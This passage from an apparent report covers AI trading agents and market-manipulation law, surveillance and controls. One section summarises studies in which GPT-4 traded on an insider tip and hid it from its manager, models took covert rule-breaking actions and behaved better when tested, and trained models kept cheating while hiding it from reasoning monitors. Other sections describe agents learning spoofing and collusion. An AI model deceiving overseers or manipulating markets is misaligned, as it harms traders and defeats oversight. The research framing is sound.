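Courts have considered the programmer's state of mind in such situations. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, cite *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 contract dispute in Singapore. After a fault on Quoine's exchange, B2C2's program sold a cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court examined what the programmer knew and believed. This made sense because the program always responded to the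 same input in the same way, but it works less well for an agent whose strategy its programmer never knew.

People may still leave evidence of intent in how they train an agent or keep using it. A developer could train an agent on the records of a successful spoofer, or reward it during live trading for misleading others. Azzutti and colleagues regard both as clear human guidance towards misconduct. If a test report later describes the pattern and the firm knowingly keeps the agent running, the case begins to resemble Coscia's.

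### The tests in force

In 2010 the US Congress banned spoofing in futures and some other derivatives, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Byrd quotes the CFTC's guidance that "reckless trading, practices, or conduct will not constitute a 'spoofing' violation". Recklessness means ignoring a serious and obvious risk, so under this guidance even a very careless developer does not break the ban. Byrd infers that a learning agent's inadvertent spoofing may not be a violation.

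Other US bans are broader. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act covers manipulation and deception in securities, and the CFTC's Rule 180.1 is a similar ban for futures. Rule 180.1 expressly includes reckless conduct, and courts have generally accepted recklessness under Section 10(b) too. But an older ban on manipulating futures prices requires intent to create an artificial price.

Prosecutors can also use the fraud statutes. In August 2025, in *United States v. Smith*, the Seventh Circuit, which had also heard Coscia's appeal, held that spoofing is fraud. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*, the court rejected an argument by three former JPMorgan traders that their orders had not misrepresented an essential part of the bargain. The ruling makes human spoofers easier to convict, but fraud still requires intent. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys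 Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) identifies proving intent as a key difficulty under both Section 10(b) and the wire fraud statute when an AI algorithm has developed the trading pattern by itself.

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation also includes a test based on effects. An order can be manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or secures an abnormal or artificial price. The article specifically covers algorithmic and high-frequency strategies whose orders or cancellations have these effects. A trader has a defence if it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that a regulator has formally accepted, but few such practices exist.

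This part of Article 12 doesn't require proof that anyone meant to mislead. EU criminal law is narrower and obliges member states to make manipulation a crime only when it is serious and intentional.

### Applying the tests to spoofing and collusion

Suppose Byrd's agent spoofs in a futures market. The firm that runs it probably hasn't broken the spoofing ban if nobody there knew of the pattern, but the CFTC could argue under Rule 180.1 that the firm was reckless. Published experiments show that an agent able to post and cancel bids may learn to spoof, so a firm that trains one without checking for this is ignoring a known risk. Article 12 is the easiest to apply, since the bids suggest demand that isn't there.

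The market maker modelled by Cartea and colleagues is a harder case, because its strategy sometimes called for its large bid to trade. The US spoofing ban would not apply in those cases, and even under Article 12 the firm could argue that the bid reflected real demand.

Tacit collusion is even harder to address under the law. In the earlier example based on Dou and colleagues, two agents each buy 350 contracts instead of the 400 they would buy if they competed. They place no misleading orders and make no agreement. US competition law generally allows rivals to adapt to one another's behaviour if they have not agreed to do so, and the EU's ban on concerted practices also requires some form of coordination between firms.

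A regulator might argue under Article 12 that the price was artificial, because it rose by 70 cents instead of 80. I doubt this argument would succeed, because it would imply that a trader has a duty to buy more than it wants to, and because the regulator would have to establish what the competitive price would have been.

| Test | Learned spoofing | Tacit collusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US spoofing ban | Not met unless someone at the firm intended the cancellations | Not met, as the agents don't place orders in order to cancel them |
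| Section 10(b) and Rule 180.1 | Possibly met, if the firm was reckless | Probably not met, as nobody is deceived |
| US ban on manipulating futures prices | Not met without intent to create an artificial price | Not met, for the same reason |
| Article 12 of the EU regulation | Probably met, through misleading signals | Doubtful, as the orders are genuine |

Azzutti and colleagues list conditions that favour such collusion, including transparent markets, frequent trading, similar assets and barriers to new competitors. But they note that real markets may contain too many variables for agents to coordinate as easily as they do in simulations.

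### Does the law need to change?

In their 2021 draft on benchmark manipulation, Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman expect manipulation law to fail against learning agents. The difficulty is intent, since an agent rewarded for profit can learn to manipulate without anyone wanting it to. Their argument is persuasive for the US spoofing ban and for criminal law generally, but less so for Article 12.

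Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, emphasize opacity more. They argue that if nobody can explain why an agent placed an order, causation may be as hard to prove as intent. Many people also contribute to an agent, from those who choose its data to those who supervise its trading, and an outsider may be unable to tell which of them is responsible. On this view, a ban based on effects helps but doesn't settle who should be liable.

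One answer is that courts already infer intent from conduct. The *Coscia* opinion notes that juries may do this because direct evidence of a defendant's mental state is usually difficult or impossible to get. An agent is in one respect easier to investigate than a person, because an investigator can rerun it thousands of times and change one condition at a time. But this requires the exact version that traded and a simulator good enough to reproduce its behaviour.

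Azzutti (2022), in *AI-driven Market Manipulation and Limits of the EU law enforcement regime*, proposes three changes:

- a definition of manipulation that centres on harm
- several layers of liability for manipulation by AI
- private "bounty-hunters" who would help regulators to enforce the rules

Azzutti bases these proposals on deterrence theory. Suppose manipulation earns a firm $1 million, regulators detect one case in five, and they hold someone responsible in half of those. The penalty must then exceed $10 million to make the expected gain negative. If regulators can never prove responsibility, no penalty is large enough. A penalty also affects a learning agent only if the firm changes the agent's reward, its permitted actions or the controls on it.

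A definition based on harm could reach too far. The sell program of May 2010 contributed to a severe fall in prices, though by most accounts its operator meant it as a hedge. If harm alone were enough, any investor whose large order happened to disrupt the market would risk a manipulation charge. Bounty-hunters would face a practical obstacle because public market data don't identify the trader behind each order. As Byrd points out, outsiders therefore can't link a large bid to the sale that profits from it.

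Others think the existing rules already cover the firm, because it has duties to test and supervise its algorithms whatever anyone intended. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million over a runaway trading program because the firm's controls were inadequate. The SEC didn't need to prove that anyone meant to disrupt the market. A firm whose agent learned to spoof on its own could face a similar case. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* reports that the law professor Tom Lin also favours strengthening existing enforcement, with help from private firms.

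This answers part of Barr and colleagues' objection, but it doesn't cover a firm that tested carefully and still missed the manipulation. Byrd's detector could discourage only the patterns it recognised, and a firm's own tests have the same limit. A firm that met its duties may owe nothing, even though other traders lost as much as they would have if it had been careless.

Some lawyers think this is the right result. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) takes this position on insider dealing, which means trading on confidential information that would move the price. EU law can shield a company from liability for employees' acts that it could not foresee. The post would extend this protection to firms whose AI systems trade beyond direct human control, provided the firms have robust safeguards. By contrast, *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* criticises EU law for leaving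 the market, rather than the wrongdoers, to bear the cost of manipulation by AI.

A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2023 would have held whoever deploys an AI system responsible for the harm it causes, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have had to prove intent, but courts would still have had to decide how much testing is reasonable.

I think it would be better to separate recovering profits from punishment. A regulator could recover what the agent earned by misleading others, even without proving that anyone was at fault, and fine only firms that tested their agents badly or ignored the results. Prison would still require proof that a person intended the manipulation. This would not help much with tacit collusion, where it is hard to say what the firms did wrong.

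### A language model that traded on a tip

Language models can break trading rules without being trained to make a profit. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a trading agent for a fictional firm. A manager told it that the firm urgently needed better results, and it then received a tip about an unannounced merger. The setup made clear that management disapproved of insider trading.

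GPT-4 traded on the tip in roughly three quarters of the runs. In its report to the manager, it usually hid this and gave another reason for the trade, such as market trends, even though its private notes discussed the tip.

The trades were simulated, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) tested newer models on a wider range of tasks. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, in about 13% of runs, and in 0.4% after training designed to prevent them. But the models behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Because the tasks differ, these rates can't be compared with GPT-4's rate of three quarters, and they don't establish how a current model would handle a tip in live trading.

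The safeguards that Oxford Law Blogs describes would work earlier. They include controls on data and access that keep inside information away from the system, which is more dependable than counting on a model not to use a profitable tip.

#### Written reasoning as evidence

GPT-4's notes look like the kind of evidence of intent that a Q-learning agent can't produce. If a model wrote that its large bid was a decoy, a prosecutor could present that note in much the same way that Coscia's prosecutors presented his instructions to Park.

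An agent's written reasoning may not describe what produced its action. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks with an exploitable reward. The models learned to use the exploit almost every time, but in most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. Reasoning that mentions no manipulation is therefore weak evidence that an agent traded honestly.

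A firm could train an agent to stop writing about its intentions without improving its behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it.

An incriminating note from one run may reveal little about why an agent usually trades as it does. In the mutual fund experiment, language-model agents with identical instructions gave different reasons and made different choices. Even an accurate note describes the model's plan, not that of anyone at the firm.

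The notes are more useful as evidence of what the firm knew. If the agent wrote about decoys for weeks and a supervisor read it, the firm can hardly claim that the spoofing was inadvertent. If the firm stored the notes and never looked at them, that would support a charge of recklessness or poor supervision. But using the notes as evidence against firms could discourage them from keeping any, unless regulators require it.

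### No confirmed case in a live market

As of December 2026, no publicly confirmed enforcement case has involved manipulation that a trading agent learned by itself. Regulators have brought many spoofing cases. Byrd notes that the CFTC filed and resolved 16 in 2020, including one with a record $920 million settlement. But in the cases against Coscia, Sarao and Athena, people had designed the strategy.

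The legal literature also relies on experiments. Azzutti and colleagues cite laboratory studies as the first evidence that agents can discover manipulative strategies, and the lawyers' article that Ropes & Gray summarised in April 2026 cites academic studies. Officials' warnings are about what may happen. In a February 2025 speech quoted by ALM (2025), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said agents directed to maximise profits "may converge on strategies to maximize returns through coordinated market manipulation".

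The absence of a case is only weak evidence that no agent has done this. A regulator may not need to find out whether a person designed the strategy or an agent learned it in order to settle a spoofing case. A firm that discovers the behaviour can switch the agent off before anyone outside notices. An investigator could trace the strategy to learning only if the firm had kept the reward formula, the training records and the version of the agent that placed the orders.

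## Surveillance of orders by exchanges and regulators

An agent's orders have to draw attention before anyone can examine how it learned to trade. Exchanges and regulators search order and trade records for signs of abuse, which is called surveillance. Their findings depend partly on how much of one trader's activity they can connect in those records.

### Who can see whose orders

Public data don't identify traders, so outsiders can't link a spoofer's bid to the sale it benefits. The exchange usually can, because every order reaches it through a member firm. But an exchange sees only its own market, so if a trader bids on one exchange and sells on another, each sees only half of the pattern.

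Regulators can link orders and trades made in different markets by using the Consolidated Audit Trail, which collects orders, changes, cancellations and trades from all US share and share-option markets. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), it is their only source of order-level information across markets. The SEC first required it in 2012, and the exchanges reported it complete in July 2024. The plan allowed for more than 58 billion records a day, and actual volumes have been much higher. The trail does not include futures, so investigators of another crash like the one in May 2010 would still have to combine its records with separate futures records.

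The trail has also become less complete as the SEC has tried to protect privacy and reduce costs. Exchanges may now leave out names, addresses and years of birth. Regulators still send brokers requests known as "blue sheets" to find out who is behind an account. The SEC expected the trail to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the 2025 budget exceeded $248 million. The law firm Katten puts the 2026 budget at roughly $156 million after cuts.

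One cost-saving change lets exchanges delete data older than three years, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). That could hamper slow investigations. For example, the SEC sanctioned Athena nearly five years after the last trades in question. Investigators who start early can presumably keep copies, however.

The EU has no single record of orders. Firms report completed trades to their national regulator by the next working day, with codes for the client and for any algorithm that made the decision. Exchanges keep their order records for at least five years and hand them over on request. A regulator can see who traded across several markets, but must ask each exchange for unfilled orders, which make up most of a spoofer's orders. The algorithm code identifies the program but does not show how the firm trained it.

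### From an alert to a report

Suppose an account on a European exchange posts bids for 8,000 shares at four prices just below the best bid. Half a second later it sells 300 shares, and within another second it cancels all the bids. This triggers a rule that flags large orders on one side of the book when they are cancelled soon after a small trade on the other.

An analyst replays the order book to check whether news or a sudden price move explains the cancellations. The analyst then looks at the account's earlier trading, which might show that it did the same thing 140 times last month and that its large bids almost never traded. The exchange asks the broker which client and algorithm were responsible.

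If an exchange reasonably suspects abuse, it must send the national regulator a suspicious transaction and order report without delay. It doesn't need proof, and it must not tip off the trader. Brokers have the same duty, so a broker may have to report its own client. The regulator can then collect records from other markets and decide whether to investigate.

People choose the thresholds in a rule like this one. A surveillance system can also use a model that learned from past cases, or one that flags behaviour unusual for the account being monitored. Such a model may catch variations that no rule covers, but the analyst then has to work out what was suspicious about them.

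The table lists common measures for four patterns. In a wash trade, the same owner is both buyer and seller, which makes a market look busier than it is.

| Pattern | What surveillance systems measure | Honest trading that can look similar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layered orders | One account's orders at several prices, their share of the visible book, and its trades on the other side | A market maker quoting at many prices |
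| Rapid cancellation | How long orders stay open and how often they trade, by size and side | A market maker updating old quotes |
| Wash trades | The same owner on both sides, or heavy trading with little change in holdings | Two separate desks of one bank trading by chance |
| Trading around the close | Share of late volume, the price move, and other positions that gain from it | An index fund that needs the closing price |

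A high cancellation rate is weak evidence of spoofing on its own. In Coscia's case, the difference in fill rates between his small and large orders was much stronger evidence. Heavy trading with little change in holdings is also common among honest traders, as it was among high-frequency firms during the 2010 crash.

### Why most alerts are false

Manipulation makes up a tiny share of all orders, so even an accurate detector mostly flags honest traders. Suppose a market produces 10 million short sequences of orders and cancellations a day, and 100 of them are spoofing. A detector catches 99% of the spoofing and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest sequences. It raises 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly 1% of its alerts are correct. In general,

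$$\text{share of alerts that are correct} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of sequences that are spoofing, $d$ the share of spoofing that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of honest sequences it flags.

If each alert took five minutes to check, a day's alerts would take more than 100 full-time analysts. A stricter detector might wrongly flag 0.001% of honest sequences but catch only 60% of the spoofing. It would raise 60 correct alerts and 100 false ones, and miss 40 cases. Even Byrd's detector would raise about 690 false alerts a day in this market if it had the same false-alarm rate as in his simulation.

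The first detector classifies about 99.9% of all sequences correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would classify about 99.999% correctly. A vendor's claim of high accuracy therefore means very little on its own. Koduru found the same problem in a simulated market with spoofers, where a detector trained with Q-learning reached about 99% accuracy but caught no spoofing. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of alerts that are correct, was 0. GPT-4, given written descriptions of single moments in the market, didn't catch any spoofing either. Spoofing is a sequence of actions, so a single moment may not contain enough evidence.

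Counting alerts by account makes a spoofer easier to identify. Suppose the 10 million sequences come from 1,000 accounts with 10,000 each, and one account does all the spoofing. An honest account gets about 10 false alerts a day, while the spoofer gets about 109 alerts. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, provided that false alerts fall on honest accounts at random. In practice, a market maker whose normal trading resembles spoofing could set off the detector repeatedly.

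Surveillance can also miss manipulation, as CME's staff missed Navinder Sarao's spoofing when they reviewed the 2010 crash.

### AI at FINRA and the FCA

Regulators increasingly use AI to search their data. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has used machine learning for about a decade, beginning with market surveillance. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, described this at a conference in October 2026 and said it had made FINRA "a better, deeper regulator". IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, which reported his remarks, gives no detection or false-alarm rates to support this.

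The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans to use an AI system called a "market first responder" to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report trades in wholesale markets. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, expects it to speed up monitoring by drawing on data that grow by a billion rows a day. The system is meant to free supervisors for more complex work, but its success will depend partly on how many false alerts they have to check.

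### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty index

A current case shows why investigators need to connect trading across markets. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) temporarily barred the US trading firm Jane Street for alleged index manipulation. Fortune (2025) reported that the firm had made $4.3 billion from trading in India in just over two years, and that SEBI would seize $570 million of it as "unlawful gains". People chose the strategies at issue, which Jane Street had gone to court to protect.

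SEBI began its inquiry after press reports about that lawsuit in April 2024, not after a surveillance alert, according to its interim order, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). In July 2024, SEBI asked the exchange to examine Jane Street's trading.

The alleged manipulation involved both the Bank Nifty index, which tracks 12 bank shares, and options on that index. A call option gains value when the index rises and a put option when it falls, so a trader who buys puts and sells calls is betting on a fall. An option's payoff depends on the level of the index on the day the option expires.

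On such days, the options market is much larger than the market for the shares. On 17 January 2024, about 1.6 million people and firms traded Bank Nifty options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the index's largest shares. Options turnover, measured by the amount of shares that would carry the same risk, was 353 times share turnover.

SEBI alleges that Jane Street traded as follows that day. Amounts are in crores of rupees (a crore is 10 million), and the second row includes the first.

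| Time | Bank shares and their futures | Index options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9:15–9:22 | Bought 572 in the six largest banks | Bet 8,751 on a fall |
| 9:15–11:46 | Bought 4,370 in total | Bet 32,115 on a fall |
| 11:49–15:30 | Sold nearly all of it, at a loss | Closed some options and let others expire |

The index rose from 46,574 to 47,177 in the first eight minutes, so calls could be sold for more and puts bought for less. It closed at 46,064. SEBI estimated the day's profit on Bank Nifty options at 735 crore rupees, or about $87 million at the July 2025 exchange rate.

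An analyst would have needed to look at the shares and options together to see a possible motive. The shares alone would have shown a large buyer that lost money, and the options alone would have shown a successful bet. A 1% fall in the index would have earned roughly 321 crore on the options and cost only 44 crore on the shares. The trader in Shearer and Rauterberg's experiment, who moves a benchmark to profit on contracts, has the same incentive.

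SEBI also had to link accounts. It identified four companies by the janestreet.com email addresses they gave when they opened their accounts, then treated them as one trader.

#### Arbitrage or manipulation?

Jane Street denies the allegations and calls its trades conventional index arbitrage (Tiwari, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*). When options imply a higher index level than the shares do, an arbitrageur buys the shares and uses the options to bet on a fall. On expiry day, the arbitrageur also has to sell the shares once the options no longer offset their risk. So neither the opposing positions nor the later sales prove manipulation.

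Arbitrage does not easily explain the sizes of the positions. It would need them to be about equal, but the options bet was more than seven times as large as the share purchases, so about ₹27,700 crore of it had no matching shares. Jane Street could legally have bet that much on a fall, since disappointing results from HDFC Bank had already sent the index down. The question is whether it bought shares to get better prices for that bet.

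SEBI's main measure of price impact is weak evidence on this point. SEBI compared each trade's price with the previous trade's price and added up the differences. For ICICI Bank, the differences added up to +1,653 rupees for Jane Street's share purchases and −1,659 rupees for everyone else's trades, although the share cost only about 1,000 rupees and fell by about 6.

Totals this large can arise when the price moves back and forth between the bid and the offer. Suppose the best bid is 100.00 rupees and the best offer is 100.05, and 1,000 times in a row one trader buys at the offer and another then sells at the bid. The buyer's total is +50 and the seller's is −50, although the price ends where it began. The measure shows that Jane Street was willing to pay the offer price, but not how far its trades moved the market.

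The timing of the early rise also leaves doubt about how much of it Jane Street caused. The index gained 603 points in eight minutes, 240 of them in the first minute. Jane Street started buying futures five seconds after the market opened but did not buy shares until 43 seconds after the open. The firm also argues that some bank shares moved in the opposite direction to its trades. ICICI Bank fell while Jane Street was buying, for example, but it might have fallen further without those purchases.

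SEBI's choice of days to study is another weakness. It took the firm's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options, kept the 19 that were expiry days, narrowed these to 17 after a minute-by-minute review, and added one day from an earlier review. It found a pattern like that of 17 January on 15 of the 18 days, and alleged that the firm had tried to influence the index's closing level on the other three.

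SEBI stresses that it used profits only to choose which days to examine and based its findings on the trading patterns. But choosing by profit favours days when the index happened to move to Jane Street's advantage. Adding less profitable expiry days would show whether the index usually rose when the firm bought and fell when it sold.

#### Where the case stands

SEBI explained in its *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) that Jane Street's trading ban would end once the firm had placed about ₹4,844 crore in escrow. The firm did so in July 2025. It also appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal for access to more of SEBI's documents.

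Two of those documents concern earlier reviews of the trading. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* reports that the exchange carried out one in November 2024 and SEBI's own surveillance department carried out the other that December, and that neither found proof that Jane Street had moved the index to benefit its options. If so, the documents could matter a great deal, because surveillance staff had reached a different conclusion from the later order.

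SEBI answers that it has supplied everything it relied on, including more than 10 gigabytes of data. Jane Street also wants order logs with details of the traders on the other side of its trades. SEBI considers those traders irrelevant because it doesn't accuse them of colluding with the firm.

The two sides also dispute a warning that the exchange sent on SEBI's instructions in February 2025, telling the firm to avoid large positions and certain trading patterns. SEBI alleges that Jane Street kept taking very large positions that May. According to Tiwari's *Jane Street to SAT*, the firm replied that SEBI never defined "large", although an internal report mentioned a limit of around 500 crore. Jane Street stopped trading for a few weeks after the warning, and resumed when it received no clarification.

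The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*, and no ruling had appeared by early December. The decision will settle only which documents Jane Street receives. SEBI told the tribunal in October that it was still investigating, so the manipulation allegations remain undecided. A year earlier, SEBI's lawyer had warned that formal charges might cover a much longer period (Tiwari, 2025, *SAT admits Jane Street appeal against Sebi in Bank Nifty manipulation case*).

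### Manipulation and collusion without an alert

Even complete records may not be enough to catch a learning agent. An agent trained against a detector may learn to avoid being flagged while continuing the behaviour the detector was meant to catch.

Tacit collusion may involve no abnormal orders. Agents that collude by trading less don't post misleading orders, trade with themselves or concentrate their trades near the close, so none of the measures in the table would flag them. Comparing each firm with its rivals wouldn't reveal the collusion either if all of them are trading less.

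A regulator would have to look at how several firms trade over months. When Nasdaq market makers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths in the 1990s, the gap was suspicious only when many quotes were viewed together. Another clue would be a one-sided response to changes in volatility, as in Colliard and colleagues' simulations.

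## Testing, trading limits and market-wide halts

Surveillance finds abuse after the orders have reached the market. Other controls work earlier: tests before an algorithm trades, automatic limits on its orders, and switches that stop it. Most of these controls date from a time when the main worry was malfunctioning programs. The best-known malfunction is the Knight Capital failure of August 2012.

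### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight was one of the largest traders of US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a botched software update. The program learned nothing and had no reward. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes what happened:

1. Knight updated its order router, the program that split customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers.
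2. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. On the eighth server, it still did.
3. Power Peg was supposed to stop when a customer's order was complete. But Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares years earlier, so the function kept sending orders.
4. From 212 customer orders, the router made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

That is roughly 19,000 trades for each customer order. Comparing the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had ordered would have exposed the fault within seconds, but Knight had no control that did this. Before the market opened, its systems had sent 97 internal emails mentioning an error, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to them.

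The case also shows how a kill switch can limit losses. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so stopping the router after five minutes might have kept the loss nearer $50 million. But a kill switch only prevents further orders. Knight was left with unintended long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of $3.15 billion, which it still had to close.

### The limits and tests in force

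In the US, the SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers that connect themselves or their customers to an exchange to have automatic controls. These must reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would put the customer or the firm over a credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it appears to duplicate another order. Each broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule.

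The EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, go further into how firms build and test their programs. A firm must:

- test an algorithm before first using it and before any substantial update, in an environment separate from the live market
- start live trading cautiously, with limits on such things as the number of securities and the size of positions
- block orders whose price, value or volume is outside set limits, and cap the number of messages the algorithm sends
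- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds
- be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once
- assess its systems every year and have senior management approve the result

The tests must also show that the algorithm won't contribute to disorderly trading. Macfarlanes adds that firms must check that it won't facilitate abusive practices, which is the requirement most relevant to a learning agent.

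Other tests measure capacity. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, a firm should have reasonable assurance that its systems can process twice its highest trading volume of the previous six months. Such a test could expose a system that fails under load, but a spoofing agent could still pass if it posted twice as many misleading bids without delay.

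### Agents that stay within their limits

Trading limits work well against orders that are too large, too frequent or badly priced, but most of the behaviour in the earlier cases doesn't involve such orders.

| Case | Orders the controls would check | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knight's router | Thousands of trades for each customer order | Blocked by a limit on repeated orders |
| VWAP agent that buys early | Purchases averaging 0.4% above the starting price | No limit reached |
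| Sell program of May 2010 | Many small orders, within 9% of volume | Stopped only by a limit on the price fall or the pace of selling |
| Byrd's spoofing agent | Bids of 2,500 shares and frequent cancellations | Slowed by a strict cap on messages, at most |
| Agents that collude by trading less | Orders smaller than under competition | No limit reached |

A price limit tight enough to stop the VWAP agent would also stop many honest purchases, since share prices often move by 0.4% in a day.

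Agents can also learn to work around a limit. If a firm rejects any order above 2,500 shares, an agent that profits from showing a bid for 10,000 can post four bids of 2,500. If the firm capped the total instead, the agent would post the largest total allowed, if that were still profitable.

Trading limits remain useful because they cap the damage from behaviour that nobody has anticipated. They restrict how much an agent can trade in an hour, and a firm can calculate that maximum without understanding the agent's strategy. But they apply equally to useful and harmful trades of the same size.

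Testing could make that distinction if the firm compared the reward with the client's actual cost, or hid the agent's unfilled bids from other simulated traders to see whether its profit disappeared. RTS 6 requires neither check. A firm that tests only for errors could approve the VWAP agent, because the agent does what its developers trained it to do and scores well.

The people who check an agent also need to understand it. A reviewer who cannot read a reward formula is unlikely to notice that it leaves out shares the agent failed to buy. In August 2025, the FCA reviewed how trading firms apply the UK version of these standards. It found that controls had improved since its previous review in 2018, but that some firms had weaknesses in their testing and records, and some compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the developers.

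### When the agent keeps learning

A test provides evidence about the version of the agent that was tested. If the agent keeps learning during live trading, its behaviour can change without anyone editing the program.

Suppose that when a Q-learning agent passes its test, it estimates that an ordinary bid earns $100 and a large misleading one earns $90, so it normally places the ordinary bid. While exploring in the live market, it posts the misleading bid once and earns $300. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring later rewards, its estimate for the misleading bid rises to $111, so it now prefers that bid. A firm that retests the agent only when a programmer changes the code would miss this change in behavior.

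Even if an agent has stopped learning, passing a test doesn't rule out that it will manipulate the market. If it trades for 1,000 independent simulated days without doing so, its true rate of manipulation could still be as high as 0.3% of days, or about one day in 333, because an agent with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. This figure applies to each agent the firm runs, and only if the simulator resembles the market. An agent that updates itself every evening would need another 1,000 simulated days of testing each night to support the same claim.

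ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) asks firms for rigorous stress tests and documentation when they make material changes to a strategy. It also holds them fully responsible for algorithms they outsource. If every small adjustment to a learning agent's estimates counts as a material change, continuous learning becomes impractical, but if none does, the agent could start spoofing between annual assessments.

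Firms could avoid the problem by letting the agent learn only in a simulator, then testing and freezing each new version before it trades. Nasdaq does something close to this with its order timer, which it retrains each week and keeps within fixed bounds. An agent updated this way responds later to a change in the market, but for most uses, a delay of a few days seems reasonable in return for knowing which version is trading.

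ESMA's briefing draws on a 2022 review of pre-trade controls. CMS notes that the briefing is not binding, though supervisors will presumably use it when they inspect firms. It also covers the EU's AI Act, but that law adds little for trading firms because its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and some insurance pricing but not trading. A firm's main duties therefore still come from the trading rules.

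### The Bank of England's position since 2024

The Bank of England has discussed learning agents more openly than most financial authorities. In May 2024 Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, warned that "deep trading agents" might collude or amplify shocks. In his speech, *Monsters in the deep*, he called for extensive training, tests in simulated markets with many agents, and tight risk limits. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported his warning that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong.

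In April 2025, the committee described a more specific danger in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* paper on AI. Models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable, and then act to make them more likely.

A market maker's reward can create this incentive. Suppose an agent earns one cent a share in a calm market and five cents in a stressed one, because the gap between bid and offer is wider. If it trades 10,000 shares a minute, it earns $100 a minute in calm conditions and $500 in stress. Spending $2,000 on trades that unsettle the market then pays off if the stress lasts more than five minutes. The agent could do this without exceeding any limit on order size or losses. (The example ignores the agent's own risk, which also rises in stress.)

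The paper presented this as a possibility, and the closest evidence still comes from simulations, in which Goldstein's planning agents created and exploited bubbles. In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

The Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in a letter published in April 2026, saying it was running simulations of AI agents focused on herding, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* also acknowledged that the risks would probably grow, "potentially rapidly".

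In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that agents responding to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted from their original goals or from public policy goals. Authorities therefore have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what the models do, as well as whether each firm uses its models competently. She raised the possibility of writing public policy goals into agents' objectives and of having a market-wide kill switch.

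Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that in November 2026 Hall again raised collusion and volatility, and also a threat to the supply of liquidity. Later that month, the Bank of England cited recent incidents in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) as further illustrations of how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. The Bank was discussing AI in general and reported no such incident in trading.

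According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the report's section on AI describes the use of autonomous agents in systemically important functions as limited so far. The committee wants safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give their agents. In the October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of full respondents had deployed agents that act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all of a firm's work, so they give little information about trading in particular.

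The committee also warned that agents could amplify stress even if each one works as intended. This is herding, a different danger from the one in the April 2025 paper, so correcting any single agent's reward may not help.

### What Project Logos can test

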